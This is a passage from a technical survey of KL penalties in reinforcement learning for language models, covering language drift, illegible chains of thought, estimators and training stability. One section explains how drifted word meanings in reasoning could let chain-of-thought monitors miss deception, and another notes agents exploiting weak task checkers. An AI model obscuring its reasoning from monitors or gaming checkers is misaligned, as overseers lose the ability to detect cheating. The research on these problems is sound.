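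Their third theorem makes the strongest claim, that limiting drift limits reward. For every drift limit $\epsilon$, there is a looser limit $\delta > \epsilon$ that allows a higher average reward:

$$\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi) \le \delta} R(\pi) \;>\; \max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi) \le \epsilon} R(\pi)$$

Here $R(\pi)$ is the average reward. To maximise it, a policy must always give the best answer. Such a policy has infinite drift because people sometimes give other answers. Any policy with finite drift can therefore gain a little reward by moving closer to the optimal one. If it was already the best policy within its drift limit, this move must take it past that limit.

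This doesn't prove that the reasoning must become unreadable, because the answer alone can account for all the drift. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, whatever reasoning they write first. A model that reproduces human reasoning exactly but answers correctly 99% of the time has a language drift of 0.14 nats. At 99.99%, the drift is 0.60 nats. The model can therefore earn nearly all the available reward with less than one nat of drift and no change to the reasoning.

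Sullivan and Koller anticipate the objection. They argue that on a problem most people get wrong, human reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer, so a model that keeps writing such reasoning but answers correctly must be using the words in a different sense, which is itself a kind of drift. However, the model could also write correct reasoning that people rarely think of, such as a new proof in plain English. Sullivan and Koller's definition counts such a proof as drift because people seldom write it, even though readers can follow it.

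The theorem also does not quantify the reward lost under a given limit. Sullivan and Koller concede that this loss probably depends on the task and may be small in practice. Their conclusion that developers must accept ever more language drift to improve frontier models goes further than the theorem. They cite DeepSeek's language reward as consistent with it, but that experiment showed only a slight loss in coding.

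### Three small models on school mathematics

If RLVR only permits drift, something else must determine when it happens. Sullivan and Koller hypothesise that drift happens when the task is new to the model. Reinforcement learning tends to favour solutions close to the base model (RL's Razor), so it puts little pressure on a model to change its language when the model can already solve the task. If the model has to discover new behaviour, it may also pick up new wording.

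They tested this on the GSM8K school mathematics problems with three base models: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They chose weak models so that an easy dataset would be difficult for them. They trained each model with RLVR, using DAPO, and separately with SFT on GSM8K's written solutions, with five random seeds for each method.

To measure how readable the reasoning was, they cut each chain of thought at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length. Three small instruction-tuned models then read each fragment, without the question, and tried to predict the original model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Reasoning counted as more legible the more often these readers succeeded. In a second test, the readers were models trained in the same way as the original model but with different seeds, to measure whether separate runs had developed similar language.

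Each legibility figure below is the area between the RLVR and SFT curves, and a negative figure means the RLVR model's reasoning was harder to follow. The first figure in each pair compares the best checkpoints, and the second compares checkpoints with similar accuracy.

| Model | Base accuracy, first answer / last answer | After RLVR | After SFT | Legibility to other models | Legibility to models trained the same way |
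|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6% / 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 / −0.28 | −0.17 / −0.15 |
| Gemma | 2% / 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 / −0.18 | −0.09 / −0.14 |
| Qwen | 41% / 20% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.56 / 0.39 |

The base models have two accuracy figures because, after answering, they went on to invent and answer further questions, and training scored only the last answer. Base Qwen often answered the original question correctly before doing this, so it could gain 41 of the 59 percentage points that RLVR added just by learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could gain little that way and had to learn to solve the problems.

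As hypothesized, RLVR produced less legible reasoning than SFT in Llama and Gemma, but not in Qwen. Llama and Gemma runs with different seeds also followed one another's reasoning less well after RLVR than after SFT, which suggests that each run had drifted in its own direction. The models' answers did depend on their written reasoning. When Sullivan and Koller replaced a chain of thought with one of similar length from another problem, the probability of the original answer dropped sharply.

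Three models are too few to establish that novelty was the cause. Qwen was pretrained differently from the other two and is far more accurate, and either difference could explain its legible reasoning. The comparison is between RLVR and SFT on human-written solutions, with no legibility score for the base models, so the gap could mean that SFT made the reasoning clearer rather than that RLVR made it worse. The readers were small models, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, and may have failed on text that a person would understand.

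The example traces are mostly readable. One problem asks for the cost of grooming a dog, at $100 with a 30% discount. The RLVR-trained Llama wrote that "The cost of the dog is $100" and subtracted the discount from "the total cost of the dog", but correctly answered $70. In another trace it wrote "2 - 25 = 23" instead of 25 − 2. The Gemma model stated twice in a row how many chicken sausages there were. The wrong noun or the reversed subtraction could mislead a reader, but the traces are far from gibberish. The RLVR traces were often wordier than the SFT ones.

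None of the experiments tested the third theorem. Testing it would require training several models with different limits on drift and comparing the rewards they reached. Sullivan and Koller plan to do this in a later version.

### Unreadable reasoning in larger models

Larger models have produced far stranger text. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning, found by the evaluation organisation METR, in which the words "Ear illusions" appear on their own between "But forging above" and a remark about the final steps of some code.

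According to Sullivan and Koller's summary of *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025), frontier reasoning models sometimes wrote nonsensical passages within otherwise valid reasoning, and removing those passages considerably reduced accuracy. Sullivan and Koller infer that the text was useful to the model even though people couldn't read it.

A later test casts doubt on the results for R1. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, an independent research note, describes a rerun of Jose's code on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The only change was the company that served the model. The average illegibility score was 2.30, compared with 4.30 in the original paper. No response scored above 5, whereas 29.4% scored above 7 in the original. Both companies apparently ran R1 with its weights rounded to the same 8-bit format, so rounding alone doesn't explain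 the difference. One commenter on the note also had trouble reproducing the original result.

A fault in the serving software could therefore have caused some of R1's gibberish, much as a high sampling temperature can make a working model write random text. Accuracy may have fallen after passages were removed because the deletions took out useful steps along with the nonsense, or because they left the model with broken text unlike anything in its training data. Replacing each strange passage with a plain-English version would better test whether the strange wording itself was needed.

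Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that works with OpenAI, have noticed the same odd words recurring in the chain of thought. Bronson Schoen of Apollo described them on a podcast, as retold by Techno 之王 (2026) in *人类，越来越难理解AI*, a Chinese technology column. The words "craft", "vantage", "illusions", "disclaim" and "marinade" became much more frequent as training went on. Schoen estimated that they had roughly their normal English meaning about a third of the time and were otherwise unclear. The phrase "disclaimer illusions" could appear in the middle of a mathematics problem with no apparent connection to it.

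"Craft" seemed to have a more regular use. The model wrote phrases like "let's craft message to final" when it moved from its private reasoning to the user's answer, so the word may have marked that step. According to Schoen, the model used this vocabulary because nothing in training required it to reason in standard English. The proportions are one experienced reader's estimate, reported second-hand, and they don't show whether the words helped the model.

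### When shorter wording pays

Text that models write for users has also become harder to read in some respects. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) examined chat replies, coding sessions and essays from 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier. They counted features that earlier research with human readers had linked to difficulty, such as long gaps between related words, three or more nouns in a row, rare word pairs, and nouns used as verbs, as in "calendar it".

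All nine frontier and near-frontier models used more rare word pairs than human writers did. They also more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in "this asymmetry bites". When the researchers translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back, many of the difficult features became less frequent, which suggests the models could have expressed the same content more simply. However, machine translation favours common wording, so this comparison probably exaggerates the effect. In the Olmo family, the change in several features grew from the base model to the instruction-tuned model to the reasoning model, which points to post-training as the source.

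Clark and his co-authors suspect the cause is pressure to pack more information into fewer tokens. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Each event had two correct wordings, one usually shorter than the other, such as a sentence with or without the optional word "that". They varied a length penalty and set the KL coefficient to either 0 or 0.04.

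With no length penalty and no KL penalty, the model's preference for the shorter wording ended anywhere between 0% and 100%, depending on the random seed, because the reward favored neither wording. With any length penalty but no KL penalty, every run settled almost entirely on the shorter wording. Adding a KL penalty made the shift more gradual but did not prevent it. The model also began to drop "that" in constructions it had not seen in training, such as after "sure". The team tested four less similar constructions, and the change transferred to one of them without a KL penalty and to none with the penalty.

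A length penalty can therefore compress a model's language even when nobody asks for compression. It is less certain whether this explains the frontier models, because their developers don't publish enough about how they train them. Clark and colleagues also measured features associated with reading difficulty but didn't test readers, and they examined replies to users, not chains of thought.

### Shorthand, residue or damage

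Strange wording could be a shorthand that helps the model, a harmless residue that the reward never removes, or a sign of damage to the model's ability to write. If it is shorthand, removing it should lower accuracy, and translating it into ordinary language should either lose information or take more tokens. If it is residue, removing it should have no effect. If it is a sign of damage, it should occur alongside worse answers, and it may appear or disappear when the sampling settings or serving software change.

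Residue is the explanation to start with because it has the clearest experimental support. In the runs without length or KL penalties, wording drifted in different directions between seeds, although every version did the task. The low mutual legibility of Sullivan and Koller's Llama and Gemma runs fits the same pattern. Useful shorthand could also differ between seeds, since many codes can do the same job, but the differences can be explained without assuming that the wording is useful.

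Length penalties give shorthand an advantage, and a limit on response length may too. But R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training, so a general pressure towards brevity is a poor explanation for its language mixing. The small Llama model's wordy traces are also hard to explain as compression.

Jose's finding that removing strange passages lowers accuracy is the best evidence that some of them are useful, but the R1 rerun leaves damage as a serious alternative explanation for that model. Different explanations may also apply to the same model at different points in training. *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought*, a LessWrong discussion, proposes that models first pick up gibberish by accident and later learn to use it. Different experiments might then find gibberish that the model ignores, gibberish that plain words could replace, or reasoning that fails without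 the gibberish. This would reconcile the mixed results, but it is still a conjecture. Testing it would require removing and replacing the same strange words at successive checkpoints of one training run.

### Dialects that form in conversation

Models can also develop unusual language without any training. In a long exchange, one model may coin an abbreviation, another may copy it, and both may keep using it because it is in their context. Their weights don't change, and the abbreviation disappears when a new conversation starts. A model's KL from itself is zero on any given text, so this dialect is not policy drift.

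Clark and colleagues suspect that long conversations contribute to the difficult wording they found. Several features of this wording were weaker in essays, which the models wrote in reply to a single prompt, than in chats and coding sessions. The three settings differ in subject and style, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a conversation. Other researchers have used prompts alone to compress text into a form that people can't read but language models still mostly understand. Sullivan and Koller cite this as evidence that models don't need readable text, and note that prompting only brings out an ability the model already has.

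Drift from training, by contrast, carries over into new conversations. In earlier experiments where pairs of agents learned to identify objects for each other, reinforcement learning shifted the meanings of words, and the changes remained in the weights. To separate the two effects, a developer can give the trained policy and the reference model the same prompts in fresh conversations. Unusual wording that only the policy produces must come from training. The two effects can also interact, since training may make a model quicker to adopt abbreviations during a conversation.

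### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers read chains of thought, or have other models read them, to find out whether a model is cheating on a task or planning something harmful. Language switching doesn't interfere much with this if the reader knows both languages. Obvious gibberish hides more, but the reader can at least tell that part of the reasoning is missing.

Ordinary words with altered meanings are more deceptive, because the reader may not notice them. In the dog-grooming example, someone who saw only the reasoning would conclude that the dog cost $100. The question makes that mistake obvious, but a monitor reading millions of tokens of an agent's work may have no such simple check. If "illusions" sometimes refers to deception and sometimes to nothing identifiable, a search for the word will produce false alarms, and a monitor that learns to ignore it may miss real deception.

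Even a monitor that shares a policy's base model and training data may not reliably understand the policy's language. The Llama and Gemma runs were hard for one another to follow, and the same may be true of large models. The Qwen runs were easier for one another to follow, so a developer would have to test each pair of monitor and policy.

Some loss of readability seems avoidable. Clark and colleagues made 21 comparisons between Claude Opus 5.5 and its predecessor, Opus 5, on features that make text hard to read. Opus 5.5 scored lower in 19 of them, and the difference was clear in eight. The comparisons cover the replies that users see, which Anthropic may have made easier to read without changing the hidden reasoning.

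## Training without a KL penalty

Many recent recipes for training reasoning models and agents set $\beta$ to zero, which removes the KL penalty. Lambert shows one such run in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, where OLMo-2-7B went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning with GRPO. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the KL from the reference model rose and then fluctuated. Lambert considers this pattern healthy.

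The KL penalty matters most when the reward comes from a learned model, because that model's scores are valid only for text similar to its training data. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one returns the same result however unusual the preceding text is. Lambert considers verifiable rewards much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models, which makes the penalty less necessary.

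A KL penalty also slows learning, because it penalizes all drift from the reference model, including the drift that new skills require. It requires keeping a second full copy of the network in memory as the reference model and running it on every response the policy generates. At two bytes per parameter, a copy of a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes.

Checkers have faults too. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) built about 14,600 tasks for training agents that work through a command line, each with a program that checks the result. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, review the tasks. It judged 76% of the checkers too weak, found that another 11% of tasks exposed the answer, and found no faults in 8%. After the team repaired or removed the faulty tasks, the same training brought a 9-billion-parameter model to 65.6% on the benchmark Terminal-Bench Lite, up from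 59.8% with the original tasks. A KL penalty would have been a poor substitute for these repairs, because an agent can exploit a weak checker with ordinary commands.

### From DAPO to Kimi K3

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, makes an early argument against the penalty. Its developers trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. They reasoned that a model learning to write long chains of thought moves far from its starting point, so a term restricting this movement is unnecessary.

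That is a better argument for a loose limit than for no limit, since a policy that has to move a long way can still move in a bad direction. The developers also didn't measure the effect of removing the penalty. In their comparison, they added five other changes to plain GRPO one at a time, which together raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 50%.

Some of those changes have effects that a KL penalty might otherwise have had. In the team's first runs, entropy collapsed and some groups of responses became nearly identical. GRPO, like PPO, limits how much an update can change a token's probability, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 1% can therefore rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% has no effective upper limit, because 1.2 times 90% is more than 100%. This means the upper limit mostly restrains unlikely tokens. The team kept entropy up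 by raising that limit to 1.28, a change they called Clip-Higher.

The team also changed how the loss weights long responses. GRPO averages the loss within each response first, so a token in a 4,000-token response counts a tenth as much as one in a 400-token response. Very long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words, and this averaging barely discouraged them. When the team gave every token in the batch equal weight, entropy and response length grew more steadily, but accuracy rose by only one percentage point.

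By 2026, developers of models for agentic work had also dropped the penalty. DAPO's developers had called it unnecessary, but Lambert reports that the Chinese company Z.ai removed it from GLM-5's training "to accelerate RL improvement". He also reports that Moonshot AI's recipes, from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3, have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model.

### A small penalty in long agent runs

TMax, the training recipe Ivison's team developed for their command-line tasks, lets an agent take up to 64 steps and write up to 65,536 tokens per task. Training was hard to keep stable, and runs often collapsed after 300 updates. The instability did not appear when agents took fewer than 5 turns, and it grew worse beyond 10. Lambert, who worked on TMax, reports that a small KL penalty made the collapse less severe but also lowered the reward, so the final recipe uses $\beta = 0$. He doesn't say how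 large either effect was.

Other changes helped more. Ivison and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each of 8 prompts instead of 8 responses to each of 32 prompts, which limited the collapse without changing the batch size. They also made the sandboxes, the isolated systems in which the agents run their commands, more reliable. They were surprised to find that this could allow a run to train smoothly to 1,000 updates instead of collapsing at 300. A sandbox failure presumably gives good work a bad score, which a KL penalty does not correct.

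The final recipe, which had no KL penalty, raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 20.5% to 29.6%. The third change the team credits with improving stability was to use more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, which reduced a mismatch that the KL penalty doesn't measure.

### When the generator and the trainer disagree

Large reinforcement learning runs usually use one program, the inference engine, to generate responses quickly and another, the trainer, to calculate the weight updates. Both are supposed to hold the same model, but they round numbers and order their calculations differently, so they give slightly different probabilities to the same token. The gap can widen when generation lags behind the trainer. TMax allows a lag of up to four updates, so a response may come from an older version of the model.

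Rounding has little effect on the probabilities of likely tokens and a much larger relative effect on those of rare ones. Many models calculate in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32. If the two programs round a token's logit in this range to neighbouring values, the token's odds differ by a factor of $e^{0.125} \approx 1.13$. This changes a probability of 99.9% by only about 0.01 percentage points, but it changes a probability of 0.01% by 13% of its value.

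Errors in earlier layers can add up to larger gaps. Suppose that the generator gives a rare token a probability of 0.01% and the trainer gives it 0.11%. The difference is only a tenth of a percentage point, but the trainer's figure is 11 times as high. This ratio matters because the responses come from the generator, so the trainer has to reweight each token's update by

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

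The usual clipping doesn't always limit the effect of such a ratio. When a response scores below its group's average, PPO and GRPO stop the update only if the ratio falls below the lower limit, and a ratio of 11 is far above it. If the response has a credit of −0.58, as in the earlier GRPO example, this token's update has a weight of about −6.4 instead of −0.58.

Some training code avoids large ratios by calculating both probabilities with the trainer. The ratio then starts at 1, but the mismatch between the generator and the trainer remains. If the generator samples a token at ten times the probability the trainer assigns it, that token gets ten times its proper share of the updates.

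Long responses make such errors hard to avoid. If one token in 10,000 has a serious mismatch, a 500-token response has about a 5% chance of containing one. A 65,536-token response contains six or seven on average.

A single bad update does little harm, but all tokens share the same weights, so repeated errors on rare tokens also change the model's predictions elsewhere. If this makes the policy produce unlikely tokens more often, the two programs disagree more often and the next updates become noisier. The reward then falls, and the text can break down into random fragments or loops.

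Ivison and colleagues tracked the largest difference between the two programs' log-probabilities over the first 100 updates. The difference spiked often for Qwen3.5-9B, but calculating the last layer, which produces the logits, in 32-bit numbers greatly reduced it. Qwen3-8B had no such spikes even without this change, so the size of the problem depends on the model. These measurements show that low precision caused much of the mismatch, but they don't prove that the mismatch caused the collapses, since the team also changed the group size and the sandboxes.

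Lambert argues that in long agent runs, drift from the generator is now a more pressing problem than drift from the initial model. A KL penalty doesn't detect this drift because it compares the policy with the reference model, not the generator. At the first update, the policy and the reference model are identical, so their KL is zero, but the generator and the trainer may already differ.

### Masking tokens where the two diverge

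Developers can remove the worst tokens from the update. Masking a token means that it contributes nothing to the gradient, while the rest of the response still counts. Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which TMax uses, decides what to mask from the difference between the two probabilities:

$$D_t = \left|\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \pi_{\text{gen}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right|$$

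This is the total variation distance between two simplified distributions whose only outcomes are the sampled token and any other token. TMax uses a threshold of 0.1.

GLM-5 uses a related method, IcePop, which masks tokens according to the ratio $\rho_t$. Kimi K3's recipe sets an interval for the logarithm of the ratio. All of these methods limit the gap between generator and trainer, but a rule based on the difference can mask quite different tokens from one based on the ratio. The example below uses DPPO's threshold of 0.1 for the difference and illustrative limits of 0.5 and 2 for the ratio.

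| Generator's probability | Trainer's probability | Difference | Ratio | Difference rule | Ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 0.15 | 0.83 | masks | keeps |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.001 | 11 | keeps | masks |

Lambert explains the reasoning behind DPPO by noting that the probability ratio for one sampled token is a noisy estimate of how far apart the two distributions are. The ratio becomes very large when probabilities are low, while total variation stays stable. A ratio of 11 on a rare token may mean that hardly any probability has moved, whereas a fall from 90% to 75% means that a good deal has.

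The difference rule therefore doesn't remove the rare-token errors described above, so 32-bit arithmetic in the last layer becomes more important for keeping them small. A ratio rule removes them, but it can also discard useful updates to unlikely tokens. DAPO reports a similar problem with clipping, where the tokens that reached the upper limit had an average probability below 20%.

In early experiments, Ivison and colleagues found DPPO more stable than GRPO. However, neither method's mask limits the total distance from the base model. The masks keep each update close to the policy that generated the text, but that policy also changes during training, so a run can stay within its masking limits at every update and still end up far from the base model after 1,000 updates.

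### The case for keeping an anchor

NVIDIA's work on prolonged reinforcement learning, ProRL, kept the KL penalty. A follow-up, *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. It used a KL coefficient of 0.0001, a tenth of the value DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

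ProRL argues that the case for dropping the penalty applies mainly to base models that have not been through SFT. It started from a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that could already write coherent chains of thought, so staying near that model had some value. But keeping the penalty isn't always better for post-trained models, because TMax also started from capable ones and did better without it.

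When the team trained with plain GRPO and no KL penalty, entropy fell sharply early in training and stayed low. Adding a small KL penalty slowed the decline, but so did DAPO's Clip-Higher and an entropy bonus that switched on only when needed. The final recipe combined the penalty with DAPO's changes and raised accuracy over the starting model by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 13.9 in coding. These gains come from the whole recipe, so they don't show how much the penalty contributed.

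As training went on, the KL penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model could come to dominate the loss, making the policy's updates smaller and smaller. When progress stalled or validation scores fell, the team replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimiser's state, its running record of past gradients.

The team divided training into eight runs and used these resets several times. When they extended the first run without a reset, scores fell sharply on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems. After a reset, validation scores continued to improve with the same settings. Each reset both replaced the reference model and cleared the optimiser, so the experiment can't show which change restored progress.

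The KL penalty also didn't prevent repetition. In the third run, which added instruction-following data, responses suddenly became longer because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop. In the next two runs, Liu and colleagues penalised responses that didn't end properly, which made responses modestly shorter.

### Why resets hide total drift

As in R1-Zero's training, each reset returns the logged KL to zero, and adding up the values from each stage doesn't give the total drift from the base model.

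Suppose the base model writes a certain kind of gibberish once in a million responses. Each of eight training stages then multiplies the odds of gibberish by ten, and developers replace the reference model after every stage. By the end, 99% of responses are gibberish. If nothing else changes, the KL from each stage's reference model, logged at the end of the stage, is never more than 0.55 nats, and the eight values add up to 1.1, but the final model's KL from the base model is 13.6 nats.

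Developers would notice if nearly every response were gibberish, but a gradual change in wording or strategy could be much harder to see, and the log would look just as harmless. To measure the total change, they have to keep the original base model and compare the policy with it from time to time, which they can do without penalising the distance.

Elastic Reset, proposed by Michael Noukhovitch and colleagues in 2023, resets the policy instead of the reference model. During training, it keeps a moving average of the policy's weights, in which recent versions count most. At regular intervals, it replaces the policy with this average and restarts the average from the initial model. Each reset reduces drift by moving the policy part of the way back toward the initial model. This is similar to rolling a run back after an alarm, but it happens on a schedule and keeps some of what the policy has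 learned.

### Collapse onto answers the reference model allowed

Resets rely on the KL penalty working once it has a good reference model. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *ARMOR*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its score on AIME 2024 began to fall, although its reward on the training problems was still rising. They then resumed training from the best checkpoint, with a KL penalty relative to that checkpoint. In a separate trial, a penalty relative to the original base model made performance deteriorate quickly.

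The KL penalty only delayed the decline at coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. A coefficient of 1.0 prevented it, but the model also stopped improving. Two ways of estimating the KL gave similar results.

Huang and colleagues also measured the forward and reverse KL after 100 further updates. Larger coefficients reduced the reverse KL sharply but had much less effect on the forward KL. The policy had therefore stopped giving many of the reference model's answers. They conclude that it had collapsed onto a few "shortcut" patterns that earned rewards on the training problems but didn't carry over to new ones.

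Suppose the reference model uses a shortcut in 10% of its answers and sound methods in the rest, and training raises the shortcut's share to 99.9%. If the relative probabilities among the shortcut answers and among the sound ones stay the same, reverse KL is 2.3 nats and forward KL is 5.9. At $\beta = 0.001$, a reverse-KL penalty subtracts about 0.002 from the reward, so even a tiny gain on the training problems is enough to favor collapsing onto the shortcut.

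The KL measurements are good evidence that the policy lost variety, but they don't identify the shortcuts. The problem is closer to overfitting, by the distinction drawn earlier, than to over-optimisation, which is what the team call it, because scores on the same kind of answer check rise on the training problems and fall on new ones.

The paper's remedy, also called ARMOR, replaces the penalty with correct answers written by the reference model. It adds one to the policy's own responses for each prompt, so that training keeps reinforcing solutions the policy might otherwise stop producing. This requires about 25% more generation. ARMOR also calculates each update as if the policy were a mixture of itself and the reference model, which allows larger changes to tokens with high probability under the reference model. When the two parts were tested separately, the added answers were enough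 to stop the decline, while the mixture raised the peak score but did not prevent a later collapse.

Continuing training with ARMOR from the best checkpoint raised the AIME 2024 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 37.1% to 43.0%, and that of Qwen3-8B-Base from 37.0% to 48.1%. These figures are probably somewhat inflated, because the team used the same benchmark to choose which checkpoints to report. On AIME 2025, which they didn't use to choose checkpoints, the gains were 2.9 and 6.4 percentage points.

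ARMOR still needs to reset the reference model, and the timing of the resets matters. With Qwen3-8B-Base, replacing the reference model after every update produced rapid early gains but unstable training later. Replacing it after each of the first 110 or 180 updates and then freezing it kept the early gains and avoided the later decline.

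## Estimating KL from samples, and the outputs a sample misses

The KL figures that developers log during training are estimates, because the exact value is a sum over every response the policy could write, and there are too many to enumerate. Ziegler's continuations were 24 tokens long, and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about $10^{113}$ continuations of that length. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, see no reason to expect an algorithm that computes the exact sum for neural language models. Developers instead sample responses from the policy and average a quantity calculated from each one.

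### Three estimators

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three such quantities. For a response $y$ sampled from the policy, let $r = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$. Then

$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = (r - 1) - \log r.$$

$k_1$ is the log-ratio from the definition of reverse KL, so it is unbiased, meaning its average over many samples is the true KL. It is noisy because many of its values are negative and cancel against the positive ones. $k_2$ is never negative and much less noisy, but it is biased. $k_3$ adds $r - 1$ to $k_1$. Since $r$ averages 1 over the policy's samples, the added term averages zero and leaves the estimator unbiased. The term is positive when $k_1$ is negative, which cancels some of the noise, and $k_3$ can't be negative because $\log r \le r - 1$.

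Schulman tested all three estimators on pairs of bell curves. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation of $k_1$ was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for the other two, and $k_2$ had a bias of only 0.2%. When the true KL was 0.5, the standard deviations of $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ were 2, 1.73 and 1.7 times the true value, and the bias of $k_2$ had grown to 25%.

Suppose that for a single token, the policy writes A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the reference model writes each half the time. The true KL is 0.193 nats.

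| Estimator | Value if the sample is A | Value if it is B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.55 |
| $k_2$ | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.12 |
| $k_3$ | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.20 |

These properties hold only for samples from the policy itself. $k_3$ estimates neither direction of KL on tokens from any other source, according to *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, PyTorch's manual page for its implementation.

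### A correct measurement with the wrong gradient

A developer who wants to penalise KL can put the estimate in either of two places. Ziegler's team subtracted it from the reward, where training treats it as a fixed number. GRPO adds it to the loss, and the software differentiates it. The choice matters because the policy affects KL in two ways: it determines which responses come up, and it determines the log-ratio of each one. For an unbiased estimator $k$, the full gradient therefore has two parts:

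$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\nabla k\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[k\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\right].$$

Putting $k$ in the loss gives only the first part of the gradient, and putting it in the reward gives only the second. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Yunhao Tang and Rémi Munos work out the first part for each estimator. For $k_1$, the first part averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the model. For $k_3$, it averages to the gradient of the forward KL. Only $k_2$, which is a biased estimate of the KL, gives the correct gradient for the reverse KL.

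Tang and Munos call the restraint from $k_3$ incidental, because it comes entirely from the $r - 1$ term that Schulman added to reduce noise. The restraint is also weak when the policy often writes something the reference model almost never would, which is when protection matters most. In the earlier toy case, the policy wrote gibberish half the time and the reference model wrote it one time in a thousand. The correct gradient on the gibberish's logit is 1.73, but using $k_3$ in the loss gives 0.50. If the reference model wrote gibberish only once in a million responses, the correct gradient would double to 3.45, but the $k_3$ gradient would stay at 0.50.

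*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses $k_3$ to log the KL estimate and the gradient of $k_2$ to update the policy. Even the $k_2$ gradient becomes biased when the responses come from an older version of the policy.

Much training code also makes the mistake of adding up a separate KL loss for each token, which ignores a token's effect on everything after it. The loss then penalises a word that leads into gibberish only for that word's own log-ratio, not for the gibberish.

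These errors matter more when the policy moves further. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with $\beta = 0.001$, and $k_3$ in the loss gave about the same reward at each KL as the correct gradient. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one, where the KL is large. The correct per-token gradient steadily reduced the KL, while $k_3$ reduced it only slightly. A gradient for the whole response reduced it faster still.

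### A Comedy of Estimators

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tried $k_1$ and $k_3$ each in the reward and in the loss, and trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems with each arrangement. The experiments used coefficients from 0.05 to 1 and sampled fresh responses for every update. The gradients below are for the logit of A in the two-token example, where the correct gradient is 0.222. A positive gradient pushes A's probability back towards the reference model's 50%.

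| Arrangement | Average gradient in the example | Shah and colleagues' training runs |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | 0.222 | Stable, with the best scores |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 | Unstable at some coefficients |
| $k_3$ in the reward | −0.078 | Partial or complete collapse at every coefficient |
| $k_3$ in the loss | 0.300 | Stable, with lower scores |

The negative value suggests why $k_3$ in the reward did so badly. $k_3$ is largest for tokens that are likely under the reference model but very unlikely under the policy. Subtracting it from the reward penalizes the policy for sampling those tokens, which makes them even less likely. Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.1% and the reference model gives it 50%. Then $k_3$ is about 493, and even at $\beta = 0.05$ the penalty is about 25, while the reward for a correct answer is only 1.

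With $k_1$ in the loss, the stable Qwen runs performed about as well as runs with no penalty, as the zero average implies. When Shah and colleagues made four updates from each batch instead of one, all the Qwen runs with $k_1$ in the loss collapsed.

The two stable arrangements, $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss, were tested on mathematics and on university physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were not part of the training. At $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen scored 64.0% on MATH500 with $k_1$ and 61.3% with $k_3$. The gap was much wider in biology, where it scored 64.7% and 52.5%. The relative advantage of $k_1$ averaged 19% across the three sciences, compared with 6% in mathematics. For Llama, the advantage was larger in mathematics, at 16%, than in the sciences, at 4%.

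Part of this gap could come from the strength of the penalty rather than its correctness. A lower $\beta$ gave higher scores in both arrangements, and the same $\beta$ may not restrain the policy equally in both. Penalty strength is a harder way to explain another test, in which the team put $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss to supply both parts of the gradient. At $\beta = 0.1$, Qwen scored 59% on biology, against 44% with $k_3$ in the loss alone, although its MATH500 score rose only from 59% to 60%.

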